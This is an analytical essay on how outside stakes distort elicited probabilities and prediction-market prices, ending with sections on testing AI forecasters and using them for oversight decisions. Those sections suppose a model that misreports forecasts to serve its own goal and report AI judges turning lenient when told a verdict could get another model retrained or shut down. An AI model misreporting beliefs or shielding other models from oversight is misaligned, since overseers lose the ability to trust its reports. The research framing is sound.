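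Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) review experiments in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* and conclude that the most popular payment schemes for eliciting beliefs discourage honesty in practice. Complicated incentives may not be worth the trouble online, since Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon found that theoretically sound payment schemes did not always produce better data than simply asking (described in 190 Research Blog's *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*).

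Hiding the payment formula and telling people that honesty pays is therefore sensible in a short experiment, but less promising for a forecaster with a real stake. She has more reason to work out how her report affects her pay, and the participants who received feedback had begun to report less truthfully within ten rounds.

The size of these errors also matters for schemes that build on lottery tickets. Rounding alone can disrupt Tsakas's proxy method, and false reports in the group that saw its chances of winning were off by 0.17 on average.

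### Refusing to bet against one's own side

A fan who would be upset by her team's defeat could hedge by betting on the other side. In *Betting your favorite to win*, Morewedge, Tang and Larrick (2018) found that people are strongly reluctant to do this. They studied supporters of American presidential candidates and of baseball, football, basketball and hockey teams. Some of the bets were free, so a fan would collect money if her team lost and pay nothing if it won. The Journalist's Resource reports that most people would turn down such a bet.

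Ordinary hedging predicts that a fan would accept a free bet against her own team, not refuse it. If money would be some comfort after a defeat, it is worth more to her then, so she should be especially keen on a bet that pays in that case. Excessive optimism doesn't explain the refusal well, because the bet has some value to her unless she considers defeat impossible. Morewedge and colleagues rule out both optimism and a general dislike of hedging, and conclude that people refuse because betting against their own side would signal something unwelcome about who they are.

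A fan like this has a stake in the bet itself as well as in the result, much as a partisan who enjoys cheering has a stake in her forecast. The tilted-probability formula doesn't cover either case.

Larger rewards leave the tilt unchanged, but if a fan loses a fixed amount of pride by betting against her team, a large enough prize should overcome her reluctance. The same should be true of cheering in surveys. The political scientist John Bullock and three co-authors reported in 2015 that small payments for correct answers, and for admitting ignorance, sharply narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans on factual questions about politics. Much of that gap therefore seems to have been cheering. Facts about the past are easier to check than forecasts, though, and a partisan who has convinced herself that her side will win would give the same forecast however much she was paid for accuracy.

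An investor who knows that an analyst owns shares in the project she is forecasting may not know which way to correct her report. If the analyst thinks of her shares purely as money, she may understate the project's chances to hedge. If she has spent years working on the project and feels that doubting it would be disloyal, she may overstate its chances.

### From dice to large stakes

With dice, experimenters can measure errors exactly because they know what an honest report would be. But dice also remove much of what makes real forecasts difficult, since people feel no loyalty to a roll and can't learn anything about it through research. The dice experiments show whether people will use a report as insurance, but not how far loyalty or hope would distort it.

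The size of the bonus's effect is also hard to explain if participants were thinking about everything they owned. In Ouagadougou, the larger bonus was worth about $18, and it reduced the reported odds of an event with probability 0.80 by more than a third. For someone with logarithmic utility and savings equal to one month's graduate starting salary, it would have reduced the odds by only about a sixth. Participants probably treated the money in the experiment as separate from the rest of their money.

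If the analyst thinks the same way, she may treat her forecasting fee as separate from her shares and not hedge at all. But her shares could be large enough to change how much she needs money, which $18 can't do. How people respond to a small bonus is therefore a poor guide to how she would respond to a large holding, and could overstate or understate how much she would hedge.

Armantier and Treich expect serious distortions outside the laboratory, because a forecaster's stake in the stock market or in her industry will usually be far larger than her pay for a forecast. The theory supports this, since making the payment tiny does not reduce the distortion in her optimal report. But a tiny payment also gives her little reason to hedge. Suppose money is worth twice as much to the analyst if the project fails, she believes it has an even chance of success, and the quadratic rule pays her at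 most $100. Her optimal report is then 0.33 instead of 0.50, but lowering it benefits her only about as much as a flat payment of $3, which a mild dislike of lying could easily outweigh.

Forecasters are more likely to hedge when the pay for forecasting is large enough to offset a meaningful part of their stake and they are used to treating one position as a hedge against another. Professional traders have this habit, but few of the students in these experiments would have had it.

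## Prediction markets whose traders have outside stakes

When traders in a prediction market have outside stakes, the price depends on those stakes as well as on the traders' beliefs. How much the price differs from their beliefs depends on how much money is on each side and on whether the traders want only insurance or also hope to influence events.

### How hedging moves a price

Suppose a contract pays 1 if there is a drought this year and nothing otherwise. The only traders are a farmer and a speculator, who both believe the probability of a drought is 0.2. The farmer will have 100 in a drought and 200 in a normal year, while the speculator will have 200 either way. Both have logarithmic utility, so an extra unit of money is worth twice as much to the farmer in a drought as in a normal year.

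Before they trade, the farmer's tilted probability of a drought is 1/3, because doubling odds of 1 to 4 gives 1 to 2. The speculator's is 0.2. The farmer gains by buying a little insurance at any price below 1/3, and the speculator gains by selling a little at any price above 0.2. As they trade, the farmer becomes better insured and the speculator more exposed, which brings their tilted probabilities together. If both take the price as given, they stop trading at a price of 0.25, after the farmer has bought about 53 contracts for a total of about 13.

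| | Farmer before | Farmer after | Speculator before | Speculator after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth in a drought | 100 | 140 | 200 | 160 |
| Wealth in a normal year | 200 | 187 | 200 | 213 |

Someone who reads the price as a forecast will estimate the probability of drought at 0.25, although neither trader believes that. The farmer expects to lose about 2.7 on the contracts and accepts this as the cost of insurance. The speculator expects to earn the same amount for taking on the risk.

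When all traders have logarithmic utility and share one belief, the price follows a simple formula:

odds in the price = believed odds × (total wealth without the event ÷ total wealth with it).

Here the totals are 400 in a normal year and 300 in a drought, which changes the odds of a drought from 1:4 to 1:3. Since only the totals matter, opposite stakes cancel. If a water seller joins who will have 200 in a drought and 100 in a normal year, the price returns to 0.2. Traders without a stake also reduce the distortion. Without the water seller, if the speculator had 2,000 instead of 200, the price would be about 0.208.

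Adding traders does not reduce the distortion if the event would hurt all of them. If a drought would halve everyone's wealth, the price is 1/3 however many people trade. The risk-neutral probability of a slump is distorted in the same way. Hedging should therefore distort the price of a contract on one company's product launch less than that of a contract on a recession or a war.

### When the price stays near what traders believe

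If all traders assign an event the same probability and none has an outside stake, they have no reason to trade at a price other than that probability. When traders disagree, as real ones do, the price depends on how they bet. *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2005) models risk-neutral traders with fixed budgets who spend everything on whichever side they think is underpriced. Suppose traders with 60% of the money believe an event has a probability of 0.3, and the rest believe 0.9. The price settles at 0.40, although the money-weighted average belief is 0.54.

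In Manski's model, a price only sets limits on traders' average belief. A price of 0.50 is compatible with any average between 0.25 and 0.75, and a price of 0.05 with any average between about 0.003 and 0.10.

The gap shrinks if traders are risk-averse, because they then stake more when they disagree more with the price. *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) shows that with logarithmic utility the price equals the average belief weighted by wealth, or 0.54 in the example. For other common forms of risk aversion, the paper calculates that the price is typically within about one percentage point of the average when beliefs span ten points. The gap widens when traders disagree more, especially for very likely or very unlikely events.

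These results make disagreement alone a weak reason to distrust a price, but we can learn little from them about outside stakes. Wolfers and Zitzewitz assume that the event affects traders' wealth only through the market itself, which excludes the farmer, and Manski's traders value money equally in both worlds. A reader therefore still needs to know whether most of the money comes from traders with something to insure.

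### Insurance, influence and control

A trader who wants insurance wants to buy it cheaply, so she doesn't want to move the price and will trade slowly if that helps. A trader who wants other people to act on the price does want to move it, and he will knowingly overpay if the change in their behaviour is worth more to him than his loss. A trader who can bring the event about will buy quietly while the contract is cheap, and then act. Her trades may even make the market look more accurate, since the event she bet on happens.

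A large trade looks much the same whatever the motive behind it. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) mentions a French trader who bet $45 million on Donald Trump in 2024 through Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, and temporarily raised Trump's odds. Observers could not tell from the rise alone whether the trader had better information, wanted insurance or hoped to make Trump look like the winner.

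### Moving a price that others act on

Before the 1999 state election in Berlin, a political party emailed its members to encourage them to buy its contracts in an election market, hoping a higher price would influence voters. The price rose only temporarily. In *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, Chen, Gao and colleagues cite this case and ask when other traders can see through such an attempt.

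The motivating example is a health agency that uses a prediction market's forecast to decide how much flu vaccine to order. A vaccine maker trades in the market and sells more vaccine if the final price is high. Suppose its private data imply a probability of either 0.6 or 0.3 that flu will be widespread. The market pays by a logarithmic scoring rule, under which a trader who moves the price from p to p′ earns 100 × log(p′/p) if flu is widespread and 100 × log[(1 − p′)/(1 − p)] if it isn't. The company trades first, then a trader with no data of his own sets the final price. If he believes the company's figure is 0.6, the company gains 30 from extra sales.

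Honest trading can't last here. If the other trader assumed a price of 0.6 was honest, a company with the low figure could move the price to 0.6 anyway, losing about 18 in the market but gaining 30 in sales.

A company with the high figure can still prove it by moving the price past 0.6, to 0.68. This costs it only about 1.4, but would cost a company with the low figure about 30, which cancels the gain, so only a company with the high figure has reason to do it. The other trader then moves the price back to 0.6, and the agency gets the right forecast. Chen and colleagues find that this works in many cases, but not when being believed is worth sufficiently more to a company with the low figure than to one with the high figure. They also find equilibria in which the company trades the same way whatever its data imply, so its trades don't reveal the information.

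The proof depends on everyone knowing about the sales motive. If the first trader might instead be a disinterested expert, the other trader can no longer trust a price of 0.6. An honest expert with the high figure would stop at that price, but a company with the low figure can imitate that expert at a cost of 18. Chen and colleagues show that when the outside interest is large enough and its existence is uncertain, no equilibrium reveals all the information. Disclosing traders' outside interests may therefore protect a market better than trying to exclude everyone who has them.

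Some companies have used market prices to allocate money. GE Energy tried this in 2005 and 2006 with its Imagination Markets, and a version for the whole of GE followed in 2008. Employees traded contracts on ideas for new technology, and the ideas with the highest average price over the last five days received research funding. An employee whose own idea was listed had a reason to buy its contracts to raise the price. Averaging over five days made a last-minute purchase less useful, but it would not stop someone willing to hold the price up throughout that period. To find out whether this method selected better ideas than managers would have, a company would also have to fund some low-priced ideas chosen at random, as decision markets require in theory.

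How long a misleading trade lasts is a question for experiment. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, made random bets in 817 markets on Manifold, a site where users trade in a play currency that they could convert into donations to charity. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they raised the price by five percentage points in some markets, lowered it by five in others and left the rest alone. They then followed the average gap between the raised and lowered prices:

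| Time after the bets | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| At once | 10 |
| 1 week | 7.5 |
| 30 days | 6.9 |
| 60 days | 5.6 |

A quarter of the effect disappeared in the first week, but more than half was still there after two months. Earlier work had suggested that other traders quickly reverse such price changes. In a 1998 experiment by the economist Colin Camerer, the effect of random bets on racehorses seemed to vanish within about 20 minutes, although he also cancelled his bets before the race.

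Rasooly and Rozzi's explanation is that traders treat the price as evidence. Someone who sees a contract rise from 40 to 45 may suppose that the buyer knew something, and so not sell it back down to 40. Consistent with this, prices recovered by 47% in a week when the forecasting site Metaculus had a forecast on the same question, and by 23% otherwise, though this difference is only weakly significant. Prices also recovered by 33% in markets with more traders than the median, and by 17% in markets with fewer.

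These markets were small, with 27 traders on average, and Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any in which moving the price by five points would have cost more than about $2. In a follow-up with 110 markets where users could exchange the currency for dollars, they moved prices by four points, which cost about $16 on average. Prices there seemed to recover faster, but the gap was still visible on each of the six days for which they had data from every market. Their results can't show how similar trades would affect a market worth millions, where correcting a price costs more but many more people are looking for mistakes.

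Like the random bets in the experiment, the farmer's insurance purchase carries no information about the event, but other traders can't tell it from an informed trade. A hedge could therefore distort the price in a thin market for weeks, and by more than the wealth formula implies, because the formula doesn't account for traders changing their minds after seeing the price.

Smart and colleagues offer weaker evidence on rich traders, from a simulated election market with 100 ordinary traders and one very large trader whose opinion is wrong and never changes. In their simplified analysis, the error in the price equals the large trader's share of all the money multiplied by the error in his opinion. If he holds 30% of the money and overrates a candidate by 10 points, the price is 3 points too high. This matches the wealth-weighted average of Wolfers and Zitzewitz. In the simulations, he needed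 about 40% of the money to cause an error distinguishable from ordinary noise. When the other traders copied the price strongly, the price took longer to recover and could swing back and forth.

The 40% figure is a poor guide to real markets. Every simulated trader receives a fresh signal of the truth at each step, which almost guarantees that prices recover in most versions of the model. Manifold's traders had no such signal, and trades costing a couple of dollars shifted prices for months.

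### Traders who can change the outcome

*On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) models two people, Alice and Bob, who trade on a result and then decide it. Each has a private opinion for or against a proposal and later votes 1 or 0. The contract pays the average of the two votes. The price starts at 0.5, Alice trades first, and the market pays traders by a quadratic rule.

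If Bob is sure to trade, and Alice thinks he probably favours the proposal, she moves the price to 0.75 and votes for it whatever her own opinion. Bob could then earn 6.25 points out of 100 either by pushing the price to 1 and voting for the proposal too, or by returning the price to 0.5 and voting against it, so a price of 0.75 is just low enough to win his cooperation. If he cooperates, Alice earns 18.75 points. The final price then matches the vote exactly, but an observer can learn almost nothing from it about what either of them thought of the proposal.

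Bob votes as he really thinks if he doesn't trade, and the collusion breaks down only if he is very unlikely to trade. If Alice thinks there is a 75% chance that he favours the proposal, she stops colluding once the chance that he will stay out of the market exceeds about 95%, and sets the price at her honest estimate of the average vote, including her own. Few real events depend on only two people, and Chakraborty and Das present the model as a worst case.

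A large real example is the contract Polymarket launched in February 2026, which pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin is higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. Someone who holds the contract may be able to tip the result by buying Bitcoin on an ordinary exchange just before the window closes. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) reports that net order flow on Binance, the largest such exchange, rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each window. The rise was almost four times as large when the contract was near even odds, where a small price change is most likely to alter the result. Part of the price movement then reversed within ten seconds.

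Dai and colleagues picked out the 10% of windows with the most unusual late trading, about 1,600. In ordinary windows, a side with a 90% to 100% chance of winning just before the close lost 1% of the time. In the unusual windows, such a side lost 34% of the time when the late orders went against it. These losses alone would not prove manipulation, since large orders based on real news would also overturn results. The price reversals are better evidence, because a price that moved on news would not be expected to go straight back.

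They also consider whether the late orders were hedges. A dealer who has sold many "up" contracts could protect herself by buying Bitcoin. But once one side is almost certain to win, the contract's value hardly changes with the price of Bitcoin, so she has almost nothing left to hedge. She would also buy the Bitcoin gradually over the whole window instead of in the last few seconds.

Polymarket records every trade publicly, so Dai and colleagues could add up the profits. They identified 821 of about 243,000 accounts as likely manipulators. These accounts made $8.2 million in the unusual windows over two months and broke even in the other windows. Ordinary customers lost $7.6 million in the unusual windows.

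In August 2026 Polymarket began to settle the contract on an average price, soon taken over the final 60 seconds. Pushing the price for ten seconds then moved the result only a sixth as far. The remedy worked, and it did not require anyone to find out which traders had a stake. Using the same method, Dai and colleagues identified 921 accounts that had made $7.4 million from such windows in the 79 days before the change. Those accounts made $8,000 in the 79 days after it. Some would have done worse later anyway, because the method selects accounts partly for having made money. But the unusual late trading also largely disappeared, which luck would not explain.

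Other traders know about an event because they are taking part in it. In April 2026 American prosecutors charged Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a soldier, over bets on the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The Justice Department alleges in *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit* that he helped plan and carry out the operation, bet about $33,000 on Polymarket beforehand and profited by about $410,000. Axios' *U.S. soldier arrested for allegedly betting on Maduro raid* (2026) adds that the American derivatives regulator had never before brought insider-trading charges over contracts of this kind. Polymarket said that it had spotted the trading itself and alerted the Justice Department (Fortune, 2026).

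If the allegations are true, the soldier got back about $13 for every dollar he staked, so the prices he paid implied that the events were unlikely. An insider's purchases push such prices towards the truth, which helps anyone who only wants a forecast, but can also warn the target of a secret operation. Betting also gives a participant a financial stake in his own work. This soldier's bets paid if the operation went ahead, as his orders required, but a participant who bet on failure would have a reason to cause it.

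Suspiciously timed bets are much more common than proof of inside knowledge. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes an Associated Press report on a group of new Polymarket accounts that made hundreds of thousands of dollars from well-timed bets on a ceasefire between the United States and Iran in April 2026. Good timing could come from inside knowledge, but when many people bet on a date, some will be right by luck.

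### Bets on catastrophe

A contract that pays if humanity dies out is the extreme case of money being worth more in some outcomes than in others. Nobody could collect the winnings, so traders have no reason to bet on extinction, just as the election expert had no reason to give any chance to the candidate she dreaded. Whatever they believe, traders would sell the contract at any price that covered the cost of tying up their money, because they would never have to pay out. A price near zero is therefore no evidence that traders consider the risk small.

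Some people get around this by reversing the order of payment. The sceptic pays the worried person 100 now, and she repays 200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity is still here on an agreed date. Let p be her probability of catastrophe before that date, and v the value to her of a unit of money on that date, if she survives, relative to a unit now. Leaving other ways of raising money aside, she gains from the bet if

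100 > (1 − p) × 200 × v.

If money is worth the same to her now as later, she should accept only if she puts the risk above 0.5. If money now is worth one and a half times as much to her as money later, the threshold falls to 0.25. If it is worth more than twice as much, she gains by accepting even if she thinks there is no risk. A campaigner who wants to spend the money on preventing the catastrophe could easily value money now that highly. Her choice still depends on her stake as well as her belief, although the stake has become a difference in money's value between dates rather than between worlds.

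An ordinary loan complicates the inference further, since she would also have to repay it only if the world survived. If a bank will lend her 100 for a repayment of 120 after inflation, the loan is better for her than the bet unless the world is certain to end. Accepting the bet suggests that she can't borrow on those terms or wants something else from the bet, such as publicity.

Both reasons applied to a bet agreed in 2024. A sceptic gave €10,000 to a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, and a supporter of the group promised €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if he or his heirs were still alive at the end of 2027. The supporter couldn't get a bank loan because he had no steady income, and he wanted to show publicly how seriously he took the danger. He put the chance that he would never have to repay at about 50%. At that probability, the terms roughly break even for someone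 who values money equally at both dates.

The sceptic's acceptance is just as hard to interpret. If he could have earned 20% after inflation by investing the money, the bet has a higher expected return as long as he puts the probability of full repayment above 0.6. Someone who put the risk of catastrophe at 35% could therefore take the sceptic's side of the bet, if they trusted the other person to pay.

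The sceptic's trust that the worried person will repay is hard to replace with a guarantee. The money is useful to her only if she can spend it before the catastrophe, but the sceptic wants to know that she will have 200 to repay. If she has to lock up 200 as security, she loses the use of more money than she received. A refusal to bet is therefore weak evidence that someone doesn't believe her own warnings. She may think the risk is 40%, which is alarming but too low for these terms, or she may not have 200 to spare.

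She could instead bet on an event that makes catastrophe less likely, such as a moratorium on new data centres, and collect her winnings as usual. Suppose she gives the moratorium a probability of 0.2, and thinks humanity's chance of survival is 0.9 with it and 0.45 without. If money is useful to her only if humanity survives, it is worth twice as much to her if the moratorium passes, so she will pay up to 1/3 for a contract that pays 1 if it does. Her fear of catastrophe then raises the contract's price, and other traders may take the rise as a sign that the moratorium has more support. If she wants the money to fight the danger, she might instead pay less than 0.2, because she would need the money most if the moratorium failed.

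## Tests of whether AI models report what they act on

AI models now forecast world events about as well as professional human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), written for the forecasting site Metaculus, compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, and chance alone would usually produce a larger gap. In the second quarter of 2025 they had won by about 20 points. Individual professionals still took the top four places on the summer leaderboard. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a similar result for people with exceptional forecasting records.

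These contests measure accuracy when the bots have no stake in the events. Metaculus tells its own bots in a prompt that they are interviewing for a job as a forecaster, which gives them a motive of sorts. But the job would presumably be worth the same to a bot however the event turned out, so even a bot that took the prompt seriously would have no reason to skew its forecast.

### Tilted by training or by motive

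Suppose a developer trains a model to forecast floods and counts its errors nine times as heavily when a flood occurs. Without having any preferences, the model will learn to overestimate the chance of a flood, forecasting 50% where floods happen 10% of the time. The wind model that Wessel and colleagues weighted towards windy days learned a similar bias.

Another model might assign a flood a probability of 0.10, plan with that figure, and still report 0.50 because that answer serves a goal it is pursuing. The two models give the same answer but need different remedies. The developer can compare the first model's past forecasts with what happened, find that its odds are nine times too high, and divide its later odds by nine. The second model's error depends on what it stands to gain. It could be accurate on every test question and misreport only when the answer affects its goal, so its record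 would be a poor guide to its later reports.

Ordinary training can also shift stated probabilities without anyone choosing weights. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked 16 models for the probability of success in 60 everyday scenarios and, separately, for the probability of failure. The two should add up to 100%, but for 14 of the models the total was higher, by 4 to 17 points on average. Cho and Koshiyama call this optimism, which seems mistaken, because a model that gives 60% to success and 60% to failure is overrating whichever outcome the question names. An optimist who consistently said 70% for success and 30% for failure would score zero on this measure.

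Their comparison of models before and after chat training is more useful here. This training, which turns a raw text predictor into a chat assistant, raised the total by 15 to 41 points in all four Llama models they tested and lowered it by 6 to 16 points in all five Qwen models. Nobody had given these models a stake in the scenarios. When a scenario stated the relevant frequency, the models repeated it and the error disappeared.

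In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) calculated the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against a model's stated probabilities for events in stock-market data. They found substantial inconsistency, and irrelevant details in the question could make it about ten times worse. Such inconsistency suggests that a model has no settled belief, or that it converts its belief into a number carelessly. It is not a sign of a stake, because an agent whose stake tilts its beliefs by a fixed weight for each world still reports probabilities that add up to one, and no bettor could guarantee a profit against them.

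### Comparing probabilities with decisions

In February 2026, researchers tested whether the probability a model states could be the belief it acts on. They gave four models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability of a condition. Separately, they asked each model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The models were GPT-5 with high reasoning, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The four tasks covered heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. Each task had 200 cases and five repetitions.

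An honest report has to meet two conditions in this setting. First, it must reflect everything the model knows about the illness and uses in its decision. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients the same 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses only one group. If that group turns out to have a higher rate of disease than the other, the model used information that its reported probability left out. Second, the model must never become less inclined to make decisions that suit a sick patient as its reported probability of illness rises.

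All 16 combinations of model and task showed some missing information, though often not much. Adding the decision to the probability clearly improved predictions of the illness in only eight of them. It reduced the squared error by an average of 15% for Llama and by about 5% or 6% for the other models. The models did better on the condition on the direction of decisions. Nine combinations clearly met it, six were borderline, and Llama clearly violated it on fever.

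A model that met both conditions could still be misreporting. Suppose it triples the odds in every report, decides on what it really believes, and considers a missed illness three times as bad as a false alarm. It will diagnose illness whenever it believes the probability of illness is above 0.25, which it reports as 0.5. Its reports contain all its information and rank the patients correctly, so it passes the test. An observer would conclude that it considers the two errors equally bad. The test has this gap because it allows the model any preferences, and an observer can infer only the product of belief and stake from the model's choices.

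Four of the six researchers went on to estimate those preferences. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues treated the stated probabilities as beliefs and calculated which penalties for a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral would best explain the decisions. They also asked each model what penalties it would use. The table shows how often each set of penalties predicted the model's decision, and how much its stated probabilities typically changed when it was asked again.

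| Model | Decisions that fit its stated costs | Decisions that fit the inferred costs | Change in probability when asked again | Change when the question mentions costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 73% | 0.09 | 0.16 |

The inferred costs have an advantage because Yamin and colleagues fitted them to the same decisions. Even so, with minimal reasoning, GPT-5's decisions matched its stated costs less often than random choices among the three options would have. Showing a model its earlier probability before it decided raised the fit with the inferred costs to between 85% and 100%. It also made the models defer less, when some had been deferring almost every time. So a model may not use a number in one answer even if it would give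 that number in another.

The last column comes close to a test of stakes. The penalty for missing an illness doesn't make the illness more likely, so mentioning penalties shouldn't change the probability. GPT-5's answers changed hardly more than when the question was simply repeated, but Llama's and DeepSeek's did change more than on a repeat. The figures give only the size of the change, so they don't show whether the models raised the probability of illness when the penalty for missing it was high. The penalties applied only to the diagnosis, so a model gained nothing by changing its stated probability. If its answer did change, the most likely explanation is that it confused how probable the illness was with how bad it would be to miss it.

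### Fixing the payoffs

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, closed part of the gap in the February test by telling the models what payoffs to use. They tested nine models, including the more recent GPT-5.6 Terra, on three tasks: screening for kidney disease, spotting the hidden enemy in games of Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each task, every model answered 16 questions about each of 500 cases, three about how likely something was and 13 that called for a decision.

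Many of the decisions were the same problem in different words. One version was an instruction to act if the probability of an event was above one third. In another, missing the event was twice as bad as a false alarm, and a third was a bet that gained two points if the event happened and lost one if it didn't. In all three, the model should act when the probability is above one third.

With the payoffs fixed, a model that distorts only its reports will act inconsistently with them. If it believes the probability is 0.25 but reports 0.50, it will decline to act when the threshold for acting is one third, even though its reported probability is well above that threshold. GPT-5.6 Terra began acting at stated probabilities close to the instructed thresholds. Weaker models strayed further, and their threshold for placing a bet was often higher than their threshold for the equivalent decision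 without one. For the best models, one stated probability predicted the other answers more than 90% as well as all the remaining answers combined.

The strongest models seem to report roughly what they act on, at least when they have no reason not to. A model whose training had biased both its beliefs and its reports would also pass these tests, because it would act on the same wrong number it reported. Detecting that bias would require comparing its reports with actual outcomes.

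Smolin and Wilder also found that two runs of one model can reach different opinions. They had two models reason about a case several times and asked for several probabilities after each round of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which round they followed. This could be an innocent explanation for some of the missing information in the February test. If a model forms its opinion afresh for each question, its decision adds information to its stated probability, much as a second doctor's opinion adds to the first.

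### Announcing a reward or a penalty

Several experiments have varied what a model is told it will gain or lose. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offered models one point for a correct answer and nothing for abstaining, with a penalty of between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. But the models' stated confidence and willingness to answer changed little across this range. On very hard exam questions, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence averaged 67% when the penalty was 10 or more, and the models still answered nearly every question. Abstaining whenever GPT-5-mini's stated confidence was too low for the penalty would have removed most of its losses.

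Confidence stayed the same as the penalty rose, which is mildly reassuring. But no model could score higher by misstating its confidence, and a model that overlooks a 100-point penalty may be overlooking the incentive altogether. GPT-5.6 Terra's behaviour suggests that newer models would respond better. However, Wang and colleagues suspect that models have a deep-seated habit of always answering, which a test of yes-or-no decisions wouldn't reveal. The habit isn't universal. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), GPT-4o abstained on 85% of the factual questions it had previously got wrong and 65% of those it had got right.

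Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, had three models forecast whether each of six other models would correctly answer each of 100 questions in mathematics and logic. In one condition, the forecasters only had to be accurate. In the other, they started with a million play-money coins, bet between 1 and 100,000 on each forecast at even odds, and tried to finish with as many coins as possible. Each condition produced 5,400 forecasts, and 81.5% were correct with betting, compared with 79.1% without.

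That difference could easily be due to chance (p = .089), since the forecasts came from only nine runs per condition. Accuracy rose 12 points from the first round to the last with betting, compared with 3 points without it. But the betting runs started 4 points lower, which left more room to improve.

The size of the bets was more informative. Forecasts backed by at least 40,000 coins were right 168 times out of 170, while those backed by 1,000 or fewer were right 74% of the time. The rules encouraged this pattern because a model made 150 forecasts in each round and could not bet more than it owned. Even a model that cared only about its average winnings had to save its coins for the forecasts it was surest of. The bets ranked the forecasts by confidence without requiring the models to state probabilities. They give no evidence about stakes, because a coin was worth the same whether the other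 model was right or wrong.

The closest thing to a test of models with an interest in the decision used AI judges, models that grade other models' answers. In *Context Over Content* (2026), three judges assessed whether answers were safe. Some prompts included a warning that the verdict could lead to the graded model being retrained, shut down or deployed. In 58 of 72 comparisons, the judges called the same number of answers unsafe, or fewer, when given the warning, and they tended to be more lenient overall.

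A wish to protect the other model would explain why the judges were more lenient when the threat was retraining or shutdown. But the prospect of deployment also made them more lenient, although the researchers had expected it to make them stricter. The judges may have avoided harsh verdicts whenever the prompt mentioned consequences. They also gave verdicts instead of probabilities, and the consequences were for another model. The result shows that mentioning consequences can change a model's assessment, but not that a model will distort a forecast for its own benefit.

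### The experiment still to be done

No published experiment appears to have made the same forecasting score worth more to a model in one outcome than in the other, though such an experiment would be cheap to run. The experimenter would first collect a model's probabilities for many real questions without mentioning a reward, then ask the same questions in fresh conversations, announcing a quadratic score and one of several reward schemes. If the model had first said 0.40 and wanted the highest average reward, it would now answer as follows.

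| Announced reward | Best report |
|---|---|
| Same score whatever happens | 0.40 |
| Score tripled if the event happens | 0.67 |
| Score tripled if it doesn't happen | 0.18 |
| Same score, plus a fixed bonus if the event happens | 0.40 |
| Same score, plus 5% of the maximum if the report is above 0.50 | Just over 0.50 |

The fixed bonus is a check. If it raised the reports as much as tripling the score did, the model would be reacting to the mention of a gain instead of working out which answer scores best. The experimenter should also ask for a decision under fixed payoffs, as Smolin and Wilder did. A model that inflates its reports would report 0.67 and then decline to act when told to act only if the probability is above 0.50.

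Announcing points may not affect a model's forecasts, so the instructions matter. Telling the model to collect as many points as possible would test whether it can calculate how to tilt its forecasts. Telling it only how the points work would test whether it is inclined to do so. A model that tilts its forecasts unasked is much more worrying than one that does so only when instructed.

Training would give the reward more influence over the model's reports. A developer could train a model with a score that counts triple when the event happens, and state this rule in every prompt. After training, the developer would tell the model that the score now counts triple when the event doesn't happen. If the model still reported 0.67 for a belief of 0.40, it would have learned to triple its odds whatever the stated rule, and anyone could correct its reports by dividing the odds by three. If it reported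 0.18 instead, it would have learned to adjust its reports to the reward, and correcting them would require knowing what reward it expected.

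## Aiming AI forecasts at oversight decisions

If an AI adjusts its reports to the reward it expects, an overseer can choose the reward to suit a particular decision. Suppose a company runs an AI system and asks a second AI, the forecaster, how likely the system is to cause a serious harm. Halting the system prevents the harm but incurs a loss of 1. Letting it run incurs a loss of 100 if the harm happens and none if it doesn't, so the expected loss is 100 times the probability of harm. The overseer should therefore halt the system when that probability is above 0.01.

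He can move this threshold to the middle of the scale by paying the forecaster 99 times as much for the same score if the harm happens. The 99 comes from the costs of his two possible mistakes. A needless halt wastes 1, while a harm he could have prevented costs 99 more than a halt would have. A risk-neutral forecaster with no other stake then multiplies its odds by 99:

| Forecaster's belief | Best report | Right decision |
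|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.17 | Let it run |
| 0.005 | 0.33 | Let it run |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | Either |
| 0.02 | 0.67 | Halt |
| 0.05 | 0.84 | Halt |

No published proposal appears to reward an AI forecaster this way for oversight. The scheme and the calculations that follow are inferences from the tilted-probability formula, except where a source is named.

### Weighting the pay or doing the arithmetic

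The overseer could instead ask for the probability itself, score it with an ordinary proper scoring rule, and compare it with 0.01. A careful forecaster gives the overseer the same information either way. Weighting helps if the forecaster rounds to whole percentages, but asking for chances in 10,000 would help just as much.

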